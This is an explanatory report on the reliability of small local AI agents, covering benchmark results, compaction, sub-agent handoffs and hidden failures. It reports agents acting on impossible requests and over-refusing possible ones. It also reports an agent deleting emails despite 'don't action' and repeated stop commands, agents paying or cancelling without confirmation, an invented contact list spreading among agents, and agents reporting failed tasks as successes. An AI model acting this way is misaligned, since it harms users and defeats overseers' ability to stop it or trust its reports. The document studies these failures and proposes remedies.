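An agent takes an unwarranted action when it acts but should have done nothing, asked or refused. The opposite mistake, over-refusal, is turning down a request that the agent could have carried out. Of the 116 cases about naming a target, 39 involved a request for a device that the building didn't have, and the right answer was an empty list. The instructions included an example in which there was no television to turn off, and the warning that "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing."

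The last two columns here are worked out from the study's percentages.

| Model | Accuracy at naming targets | Correct on 77 possible requests | Correct on 39 impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 0 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 59 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 20 | 39 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0% | 60 | 5 |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 34 of the 39 impossible requests (87.2%). Qwen3.5 0.8B acted on none of them, but it returned an empty list in all 116 cases, so this result doesn't show that it could recognize impossible requests. Qwen3.5 4B also refused too often. It returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests, but it handled 20 of the other 21 correctly.

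Accuracy alone doesn't show how differently these models fail. Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B are only five points apart, but Gemma4 E2B would switch on the wrong lamp, while Qwen3.5 4B would switch on none. Accuracy also depends on the mix of possible and impossible requests. Qwen3.5 2B beats the 4B model on this test, where a third of the requests are impossible. If half were impossible, the same success rates would give the 2B model 55% and the 4B model 63%.

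One remedy is to test agents on pairs of requests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act on one and hold back on the other. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so always acting scores zero, as does always refusing. The best of 17 large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models succeeded at 80.6% of the tasks they should have acted on and held back on 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. In one task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out the contradiction.

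Being better at tasks didn't make models more cautious. A model that completed one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with imitation versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. The five best models on OpenClaw succeeded at 53–63% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7–23% of the safety tests, and the more successful ones weren't consistently safer. A better small model may therefore not be more cautious, but neither study included models that fit on an ordinary laptop, and nobody has checked this with the same tests.

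Restricting the output to the names of existing devices would not have stopped most of the commands that Kasnesis and colleagues examined. The harness already has the name of every device in the house, and constrained decoding could prevent the model from writing any other. But of the 70 device commands that models issued in response to impossible requests, 53 (76%) named a real device, which the model had substituted for the missing one. The restriction would have let those through. For the other 17, it would have pushed the model towards a real device unless an empty list was still allowed.

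### The wrong person or the wrong repository

The same mistake could send mail to the wrong address. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward the backup report to Dana at the hosting company, and the only Dana in the address book is a former colleague. A model that behaved like Gemma4 E2B would choose the former colleague, and send_mail would accept the address because it is real. The agent could also use open_issue to publish details of the user's server in a public repository whose name resembles the private one's. This is an inference from the home-automation results, since Kasnesis and colleagues did not test mail or repositories.

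Closer evidence for mail comes from *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), which tested models of up to 4 billion parameters in a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Training Qwen3-4B in this office raised its success on a harder set of tasks, including kinds it hadn't seen, from 52% to 81%. But the trained model never asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant, although its instructions told it to ask when information was missing. When scheduling a meeting, it invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks, about as often as if it had chosen between the two at random. It also deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks, although the request gave the date.

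Training made one of these problems worse. When the user asked for a reply to someone who hadn't written, the trained model sent one anyway in 29 of 47 tasks. It handled 38% of these tasks correctly, compared with 75% before training. A second version, trained on cleaner data, handled 19% correctly, which rose to 58% after adding examples in which the right answer was to decline. But in 547 tasks with shopping tools it had never seen, the model trained with those examples paid, cancelled or claimed refunds without confirmation 42 times. The version without them did so 24 times, and the original model 7 times.

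These were short tasks with template-written requests, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real inbox. But larger models also substitute something plausible, and they do it in tasks other than mail. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases, and found such substitutions in models from 32 to 671 billion parameters. The largest of the three models, DeepSeek V3.1, was also the most reliable. Roig attributes this to its training rather than its size, because the earlier DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower.

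### Getting a small model to ask

Small models tend to call a tool even when they shouldn't. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on single requests. The models made a call 92–99% of the time when one was appropriate, but made no call only 2–42% of the time when it wasn't, for example because the user had asked for music without naming a song.

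They also looked inside the models for a cause. They identified internal signals that go with calling a tool and others that go with asking the user, and took the difference in strength between the two, *m*. They then fitted

P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

where β measures how much the signals matter and β₀ is a fixed lean towards calling. If the decision depended only on the signals, β₀ would be zero and balanced signals would give even odds. It was positive in all six models. With balanced signals, Qwen3.5 4B still had an 89% chance of making the call. The model may therefore register that something is missing and call the tool regardless.

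The obvious response is to tell the model to ask. Shi and colleagues added one sentence to the request, telling the model to ask before acting if necessary details were missing:

| Model | Calls when it should | Holds back when it should | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96% | 38% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, told to ask | 68% | 79% | 73% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% | 42% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 8B, told to ask | 36% | 87% | 59% |

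The sentence mostly replaced unwarranted calls with unnecessary questions. It worked much better on a second test of 100 requests, where Qwen3.5 9B held back in 90% of the cases where it should have, up from 40%, and still made 92% of the calls it should have. So the instruction is worth trying, but an owner has to measure both rates on the model they use. Adjusting the model's internal signals directly had a smaller effect with fewer side effects, raising Qwen3.5 9B to 75% overall on the first test. This method failed on the smallest model, and few home users could set it up.

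Software, rather than the model, can also ask the user for missing information. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine local models 157 biomedical tools and 174 requests that each left out a required value. The best model chose the right tool, filled in the values the user had provided and reported the missing one in only 5.7% of cases. One set-up invented the missing value 62.1% of the time. The two set-ups that most often declined requests no tool could serve also failed to make a call for 24.3% and 36.5% of the requests they should have carried out. The models had no instructions beyond the request, so a good prompt might have helped.

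In their alternative, ordinary code turns each step into a multiple-choice question and a model of 4 to 35 billion parameters gives a probability for each option, so the model never writes a value. The first question lists every tool plus "none of these". The next asks whether the chosen tool can do what the user wants, and the agent declines if the probability that it can is below 0.5. For each field, the options come from the request and the tool's schema. If a required field has no value, the code asks the user for it with a fixed message. Depending on the model, this worked for 86–94% of the incomplete requests, and the agents skipped no more than 3.3% of the complete ones.

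A normal harness also detects an empty field, but a language model rarely leaves one empty. The multiple-choice method works because the model can't invent a missing value, though in a few cases it still picked another value from the request. Such an agent can't compose text, so it might suit search_mail or read_log, but it couldn't write the text of an issue or a reply.

Hosted models are not very good at asking users for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of information tasks, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. A small model can learn to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an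 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask questions about software tasks before work begins. It matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Asking questions is a poor way for an agent to learn limits that the user never mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five large models on 48 file and command-line tasks with parts of the instructions removed or blurred. When the goal was unclear, many runs stopped before the task was finished. When the limits on what the agent could touch were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with those limits fell by 73. Some violations are unavoidable, since no agent can obey a rule it hasn't seen, but the user gets a finished job and no sign that anything went wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have helped complete unfinished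 tasks but left most of the violations in place.

### A model for each kind of call

If a model's ability depends on the kind of decision, its owner can test each kind separately and give each one the smallest model that passes. The harness knows which kind of call it is about to make, so the assignment is just a setting. Belcak and colleagues had proposed this in general terms, and Kasnesis and colleagues tried it on a running system. For the backup agent, it would go roughly like this:

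1. Record real calls and sort them by kind.
2. Write test cases for each kind, including requests that the agent should turn down.
3. Set one pass mark for acting correctly and another for holding back.
4. Pick the smallest model that reaches both marks.
5. Try out the whole system, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Kasnesis and colleagues used a slightly different rule, choosing the most accurate local model for each kind and the smallest in a tie. They compared six arrangements on the 280 cases:

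| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost of hosted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 for everything | 89.6% | $3.06 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model for each kind | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma4 26B for everything | 90.7% | $0 |

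Most of the saving comes from using a small model to name targets. The prompt for that step lists every device in the building and averages 28,122 tokens, so the step accounted for 81% of the Sonnet bill. Gemma4 12B named the targets correctly in 95.7% of cases at no charge.

Mixing local models achieved much less. Using the best local model for each kind of case got 257 cases right, against 254 for Gemma4 26B alone. Even that small gain is overstated, because the same test cases were used to choose the models and to score the mixture. A laptop user would also have to keep several models in memory or wait for them to load. Running one local model that is good enough at every step will usually make more sense, with a smaller one added to sort requests only if speed matters.

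The study's figures also suggest a cheaper arrangement that it didn't list. Gemma4 26B scored higher than Sonnet at planning, 44 cases to 42, so planning locally and sending only the code to Sonnet would have scored 94.6% for $0.42.

Kasnesis and colleagues then tested three arrangements in one of the buildings with 46 requests. A person judged whether the right thing had happened, whether everything else had stayed unchanged, and whether the agent's reply was true.

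| Arrangement | Immediate commands | Scheduled or triggered jobs | All | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosted | 25 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 40 of 46 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code hosted | 24 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 39 of 46 | $0.70 |
| All local | 24 of 26 | 12 of 20 | 36 of 46 | $0 |

Excluding three requests that ran into faults elsewhere in the system, the first two arrangements both score 39 out of 43 and the local one scores 35. The most striking unwarranted action came from the hosted arrangement, which switched on every light in the house when asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened. The arrangements with local models replied that there was no door sensor. The trial is small, and its single judge knew which arrangement was running, so it can't establish that partial hosting is as good as full hosting. It supports the main prediction from the earlier test, that going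 fully local reduces performance most where the agent has to plan and write programs.

A fixed assignment of task types to models can't adjust when a request of a usually easy type is hard. *AgentRouter* (2026) instead describes a classifier with 12 million parameters that picks a model at every step, but this adds a component that can pick the wrong one. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) recommends starting with a fixed assignment, which it reports reaches about 83% of the performance of ideal model selection on coding tasks.

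Sending even a few calls to a hosted model loses some of the benefits of running locally. Those steps need a connection, they cost money, and their prompts leave the machine. How much data leaves depends on the step. In the 280-case test, the code prompt averaged 814 tokens and described one program, while the planning prompt averaged 9,703 and included the list of devices. Kasnesis and colleagues had shortened both prompts for the test, and Wactorz sends longer ones in everyday use. In the backup example, the orchestrator does the planning, and its prompt also contains whatever the sub-agents have reported from the user's mail and logs.

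## Long tasks and work handed to sub-agents

Even a model that rarely gets a step wrong will often fail at a long job. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent of one another, then

P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 12 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 78% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 54% | 36% | 8% |

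The backup job takes at least twelve model outputs, so a model that gets 95% of them right would finish it without a mistake only about half the time. To finish a 20-step job without a mistake nine times out of ten, it would need 99.5% accuracy at each step.

Real steps are rarely independent, and retrying failed steps raises these figures a lot. Suppose the harness detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success as the first attempt. At 95% per step, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%. If the harness detects only half of the failures, the chance is 59%. An error message from a tool therefore threatens a long job much less than a plausible wrong answer, which is harder to detect.

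Second attempts help less when the mistake comes from a consistent weakness in the model. A model that misreads a date will probably misread it again, and so will another session of the same model checking its work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The four agents in the backup example can all be sessions of one model, so their mistakes probably overlap even more. Models also tend to lose track of the task as a session gets longer, which makes later steps less reliable.

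An average success rate doesn't show how consistent a model is. One model might always pass the same 80% of its tasks, while another has an 80% chance of passing each task. If each task runs five times, the first model passes 80% of them on all five runs, and the second only about 33%. The first is easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks to avoid. Consistency figures for small models are scarce. The closest come from the database study by Bozoğlan and colleagues, where Granite 4.2 3B passed 28 of 30 runs in its best session. A daily job that succeeded at that rate would have about a 50% chance of succeeding ten days in a row.

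### How an instruction gets lost

A long session also leads to compaction. Typically, once the session fills a set share of the context window, such as 80%, the harness has a model summarise the goal, the progress and the next steps, and the agent continues from that summary without the original text.

Such a summary can describe the task well and still leave out a rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for an instruction that governs how the agent does a task and stays in force for the rest of the session, such as a request to see every draft before it goes out. A summary that omits a side constraint can still state the whole goal, so nothing looks missing.

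This is apparently what happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose account of her OpenClaw agent spread widely in February 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes her posts on his weblog. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there. (A stop message in the chat is only more text for the model, which is why a dependable stop control has to work outside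 it.)

Yue said that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". She had already deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

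No independent source has confirmed this account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not verify what happened to the inbox. Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were lost, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. That entry relies on a single news article, and the OECD's entry is a machine-written summary of press reports. The incident is also not evidence about small models, because Yue's posts don't name the model and an agent on a Mac mini may well use a hosted one.

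Wang and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulated inbox with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model too large for most home computers. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the session into a summary, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and 28 of the 75 where it didn't. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was still in the context.

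### Small models as summarisers

The home-sized model in these tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost nearly all the rules when it summarised sessions with many tool calls. Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into histories of 100,000 tokens and checked which ones remained in the summaries. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules. In sessions with many tool calls, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 0.9% to 2.5%, depending on how firmly the user had worded the rule. With the same summarising prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% to 24%.

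Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-using sessions. A laptop with a small context window would therefore lose fewer rules each time it compacted a session, but it would compact more often. If each round kept 90% of the rules, 66% would survive four rounds. Neither Wang and colleagues nor anyone else seems to have measured the net effect over a whole session on a home computer.

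*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction can make models break rules set earlier in a session. Each test session set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and after some ordinary work included a request that would break it. With the full history available, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction they did so in 30% of cases, which was also the figure for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that NVIDIA recommends for a 24 GB graphics card. In a separate test, four rounds of compaction raised the rate to 78%. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, so these rates are higher than a harness that allows longer summaries would produce. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that existed only in the conversation, such as a user's spending limit, but by only 6 for things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as wiping a live database.

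Whether a rule survives summarization depends on the model that writes the summary. GLM-5.1, a large downloadable model, broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen's result suggests that if an owner used a hosted model for the work and a small local one for the summaries to save money, the agent would lose rules as often as the small model does.

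Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing models with very large context windows to compact their context barely changed benchmark scores. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

One fairly inexpensive remedy is to remove text without rewriting anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on programming tasks in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them, and cost less. In a mail session, the bodies of old messages take up most of the space, so the harness can drop those and keep every word the user wrote.

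Another remedy is to store the rules outside the history and put them back after each compaction, which Chen calls pinning. In the same tests, pinning reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. The rules must first be identified, and a small model can do this well. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B read the user's messages one at a time and copy any rule into a list. It captured 90% to 95% of the rules and took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history.

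Saving a rule to the agent's memory doesn't necessarily protect it from compaction. According to Windows Central, Yue's agent wrote afterwards that it had stored her rule in its memory. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule was in a memory entry that the harness could summarise, but caused none when the rule was in the standing instructions, which the harness left unchanged.

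### One wrong date

Handing work to a sub-agent creates a similar problem even in a short session. A sub-agent starts with an empty history and has only the information in its assignment. The orchestrator receives only the sub-agent's report. Both messages are summaries that can leave something out. If the user has asked to see the issue before it goes public, the orchestrator must copy that rule into the repository sub-agent's assignment.

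Most agents write these messages in ordinary prose, which makes small mistakes hard to spot. For example, if a backup failed at 02:14 on 5 December, the log sub-agent might find the right entry but report the date as 4 December.

| Session | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A request to explain last night's failure | Reports that the server refused the connection at 02:14 on 4 December |
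| Mail | A request for notices about 4 December | Finds the maintenance notice for 5 December, rejects it because the date doesn't match, and reports that the company sent nothing relevant |
| Repository | The date, and the news that the hosting company isn't to blame | Finds a change to the upload settings from 3 December and opens an issue that blames it |
| Orchestrator | Three reports that agree with one another | Tells the user that the change of 3 December broke the backup |

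After the first mistake, every tool call is valid and each sub-agent does what its assignment asks. Combining the reports makes matters worse, because their agreement looks like confirmation when all three rest on the same wrong date. (A sub-agent can also report work it never did, which is a separate problem.)

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using different models didn't stop the error from spreading, so mixing models is at best a partial remedy for shared blind spots.

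### Which errors an agent recovers from

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, measured what happens after different kinds of error. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied compaction.) They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of sums, each using the previous result, and planted one fault per run. They then repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application passing through four departments. The second column gives the nearest equivalent in the backup job.

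| Fault | In the backup job | Correct result, sums | Correct result, loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | read_log returns an error | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | It doesn't say which server to check | 30% | 40% |
| The context is corrupted | The wrong date | 0% | 0% |
| Two results conflict | The log and the mail give different times | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early | The issue goes up before the mail search ends | 0% | 0% |

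When the tool failed, the model calculated the sum itself, but it never recovered from a corrupted value. Retrying only delayed the discovery of the fault, because the fault persisted. Asking the mail sub-agent to search again for 4 December would fail for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern, except that Opus resolved 10% of the conflicts.

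Excluding tool failures, a single fault spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. This increase is largely built into the test, since a sum with a wrong number in it is nearly always wrong. A fault in a mail search can do less damage. For example, the mail sub-agent might mention the notice for 5 December, and the orchestrator might notice the discrepancy.

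The task is artificial in other ways. A single model performed every stage, the faults came from the prompt, and all three models tested were hosted Claude models. A 9-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't recover more often, but OrchestraBench doesn't measure how much worse it would do. The benchmark's most useful result is the contrast between errors a model can detect and those it can't, which matches the arithmetic of retries.

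### Can a small model run the team?

Newer home-sized models do better as orchestrators than their size suggests. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as orchestrators, each with the same team of sub-agents built on Gemma 4 models that can run locally. The orchestrator could read only text and part of the files, so it had to delegate the rest. The test had 41 scenarios with 258 rounds of questions, and new files sometimes arrived between rounds and changed the right answers. The overall score is the share of correct rounds multiplied by the average of four measures of how well the orchestrator chose models, tools and files for its sub-agents.

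| Orchestrator | Correct rounds | Share of granted files that sub-agents opened | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 40.8% | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 43.2% | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60.9% | 40.7% | 46.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6% | 37.9% | 43.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 11.7% | 15.3 |

Qwen3.6 27B came within a few points of two hosted models, but no orchestrator was dependable over a whole scenario, which averaged about six rounds. If rounds were independent, even Claude Fable 5 would get six in a row right only 17% of the time, and Xiong and colleagues report that almost no runs had every round correct. One recurring failure was keeping an outdated fact. In one scenario, the orchestrator acknowledged a correction in conversation but never changed the document it was preparing.

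All twelve orchestrators also gave their sub-agents far more access than they needed. Even in the best case, sub-agents opened fewer than half of the files they had permission to read, and the extra access didn't improve the results. In the backup job, the equivalent would be giving the log sub-agent access to the whole home folder. The owner can avoid this by setting fixed permissions for each sub-agent in the harness.

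An older small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did much worse in Gao, Jin and colleagues' *SwarmBench* (2026), which covers eight kinds of task. As orchestrator, it averaged 25.2 points against 50.5 for GPT-5.4, and it often cost more to run because it took redundant steps. Models in general were weakest at combining the sub-agents' results. One of the tasks, finding the cause of a fault in a computer system from logs and other records, resembles the backup job. GPT-5.4 scored 10.0 on it and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0. Those systems are far more complicated than one laptop's backup, but the result is a reason to check the evidence before trusting a small orchestrator's diagnosis.

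The two tests used different tasks and rules, as well as models of different ages, so comparing them doesn't show how much small models have improved. Neither test included an orchestrator as small as the 9-billion-parameter model in the example.

### When sub-agents are worth having

Sub-agents help with two weaknesses of small models: handling long contexts and choosing from many tools. The log sub-agent can read thousands of lines and return a single sentence, so the orchestrator's context window stays nearly empty. This postpones compaction and the loss of instructions that comes with it. Sub-agents also allow shorter tool lists, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's score in tests by Kadekodi and colleagues. A sub-agent with few tools can also keep untrusted text away from the agent that takes actions.

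CAMPHOR, a 2024 design for assistants that run entirely on a phone, is built around this idea. A small model at the top splits the user's request among specialist agents that look up personal information, call tools or plan. The agents share parameters, so the phone doesn't need to hold a full model for each. Running several sessions of one model on a laptop saves memory in the same way. CAMPHOR uses models fine-tuned for these roles, though, so its results don't carry over to a general model that is assigned its role only through a prompt.

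The best evidence on whether delegation helps comes from much larger models. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 166 office tasks, once alone and once with the option of using sub-agents. The downloadable models all had at least 284 billion parameters. Delegation raised the cost for nearly every model, and its effect on the results varied. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 each completed 10 percentage points more tasks with sub-agents, but the cost per task rose by $1.00 for Qwen3.8-Max and fell by $0.40 for Kimi K3. Both hosted models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse with sub-agents.

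GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for them, and its cost rose by $4.20 per task. In more than half of the cases where adding sub-agents turned a success into a failure, a sub-agent failed and the main agent passed the failure on. Sub-agents helped partly by keeping bulky material out of the main session and partly by running in parallel. But in 305 of the 625 cases where the set-up with sub-agents did better, the main agent had done all the work itself.

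Ding and colleagues found that even with a correct delegation plan for each task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded about as often as it did alone, in about 13% fewer steps but at roughly three times the cost. The step count is lower because sub-agents running in parallel are counted only once. A laptop that runs them one after another would lose most of that saving and still have to do the extra computation. On a home computer, the reasons to use a sub-agent are therefore to shorten the context and to limit the tools. A job that fits comfortably in one session with three or four tools may not need one.

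Specialised sub-agents worked better than general ones. With general sub-agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to delegate in 53% of the tasks that called for it and delegated in 57% of the tasks that didn't. When each sub-agent had a specific field, those rates were 17% and 9%. For a fixed set of jobs such as mail, logs and code, the owner can avoid both mistakes by writing the division of labour into the harness.

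### Typed handoffs, checkpoints and shorter chains

A typed handoff replaces the prose report with a fixed set of fields, like the arguments of a tool call. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney. The prose request omits the departure airport and the class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the usual values and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields are visible and the booking agent asks for them. In the backup job, the log sub-agent might return this:

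```json
{"event": "backup_failed",
 "date": "2026-12-05",
 "time": "02:14",
 "cause": "connection refused",
 "source": {"file": "backup.log", "line": 1182}}
```

The schema alone wouldn't catch the wrong date, since 2026-12-04 is also a valid date. The last field lets ordinary code open line 1182 of the log, compare its date and time with those in the report, and block the handoff if they differ. Because this check doesn't rely on the model, it can expose errors the model missed, before any later step depends on them.

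Typed handoffs are less dependable with small models, which often invent a value for a field they should leave empty. The harness must enforce the schema only after the sub-agent has finished using its tools. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective measures and cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. They don't measure how many of those failures a schema would have prevented.

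A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can return to. The harness should save one right after a check succeeds, such as when the date matches the log, because a checkpoint of an unchecked result could preserve a mistake. If the final answer turns out to be wrong, the harness can restart from the checkpoint instead of repeating the last step with the same bad information. OrchestraBench offers some support for this approach. The model recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it received a trusted value from before the fault and permission to correct the error, compared with 8% with permission alone. A rollback can't undo actions such as sending an email, so the harness should run its checks before any call to send_mail or open_issue.

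Limits on depth keep the chain of dependent steps short. The simplest rule is that sub-agents may not create sub-agents. The evidence for any particular limit is thin. It is mainly the growth in damage in OrchestraBench, which is partly built into the benchmark. The order of the work also matters. In the example, the mail sub-agent took its date from the log sub-agent, but the harness could have worked out the date of "last night" from the computer's clock and given it to both. The mail sub-agent would then have found the maintenance notice, and its report would have contradicted the wrong date in the log report.

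Ordinary code can also take over whole steps. Reid and colleagues advise checking whether a fixed workflow would be enough before building an agent. A script could fetch last night's log entries, the hosting company's recent messages and the backup program, and put them in one prompt if they fit. The model would then have to produce perhaps three outputs instead of twelve. If each had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be 86% instead of 54%.

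## Errors that nobody notices

Even a short workflow with few model outputs will sometimes fail. The harm depends partly on whether the user notices, since someone who knows that the agent didn't open an issue can open it themselves. But some failures look exactly like a completed task to the user.

### What the user sees

Here are five ways the backup job could go wrong, with the reply the user might get each time.

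| Error | What happens | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The model server runs out of memory while the log sub-agent is working | An error message, or nothing |
| Honest failure | The project's server rejects open_issue because the login has expired, and the agent says so | "Maintenance stopped the backup. I couldn't open an issue because the login has expired." |
| False success | The server rejects open_issue, but the agent reports that it worked | "Maintenance stopped the backup. I've opened an issue." |
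| Silent omission | The mail sub-agent searches for "backup" and misses a notice headed "Planned maintenance" | "The server refused the connection. I found no email about the backup." |
| Invented result | read_log returns an empty text, and the model makes up a cause | "The upload stopped at 02:14 because the disk was full." |

When the agent crashes or reports that it failed, the user knows that something is left to do. The user would have to check the project's list of issues to discover the false success, and read the log to discover the invented result. The silent omission is harder to catch because every statement in the reply is true. The user would have to search the mailbox again with better terms, which is the work they gave the agent.

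The categories overlap. An agent that says "reminder set" without calling any tool has both invented a result and reported a false success. Researchers also define the categories differently, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

The program's own status is little help in detecting failures. In the database study by Bozoğlan and colleagues, 1,405 of the 2,204 runs that stopped normally produced no answer.

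### How often agents report failures as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what agents claimed at the end of a task with the actual state of the system. Most of the data comes from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight large models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked the database after each conversation and found 1,730 failures, which Advani sorted by the agent's last message. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent claimed, for example, that a refund had gone through, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted failure or handed the conversation over to a person.

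A second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a test with email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
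| Personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

In the telecom conversations, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which may have kept the agents from making false claims. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because only one domain allowed such checks and it also differed from the others in other ways.

The 75.8% figure for personal apps is the share of 1,879 failed runs that the agent recorded as successes. It does not measure how often these agents fail. Advani included only failed runs in which the agent recorded a status, leaving out another 3,120 that stopped without one. The study also excluded two kinds of agent that always record success.

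The share of failures that agents reported as successes varied widely between models. In customer service tasks, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking. In the personal apps, the share was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

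A simple sum shows why a user might not notice. Suppose an agent does 200 tasks a month and fails at 10% of them, and that it reports 45% of its failures as successes:

200 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 9

The user gets 11 reports of failure and 189 of success, of which nine are false. About 95% of the success reports are true, so spot-checking a few will usually turn up nothing wrong. At the telecom rate of 3%, there would be fewer than one unnoticed error a month. The 10% failure rate is only an assumption, the 45% comes from large models doing customer service, and the calculation doesn't cover replies that are true but incomplete.

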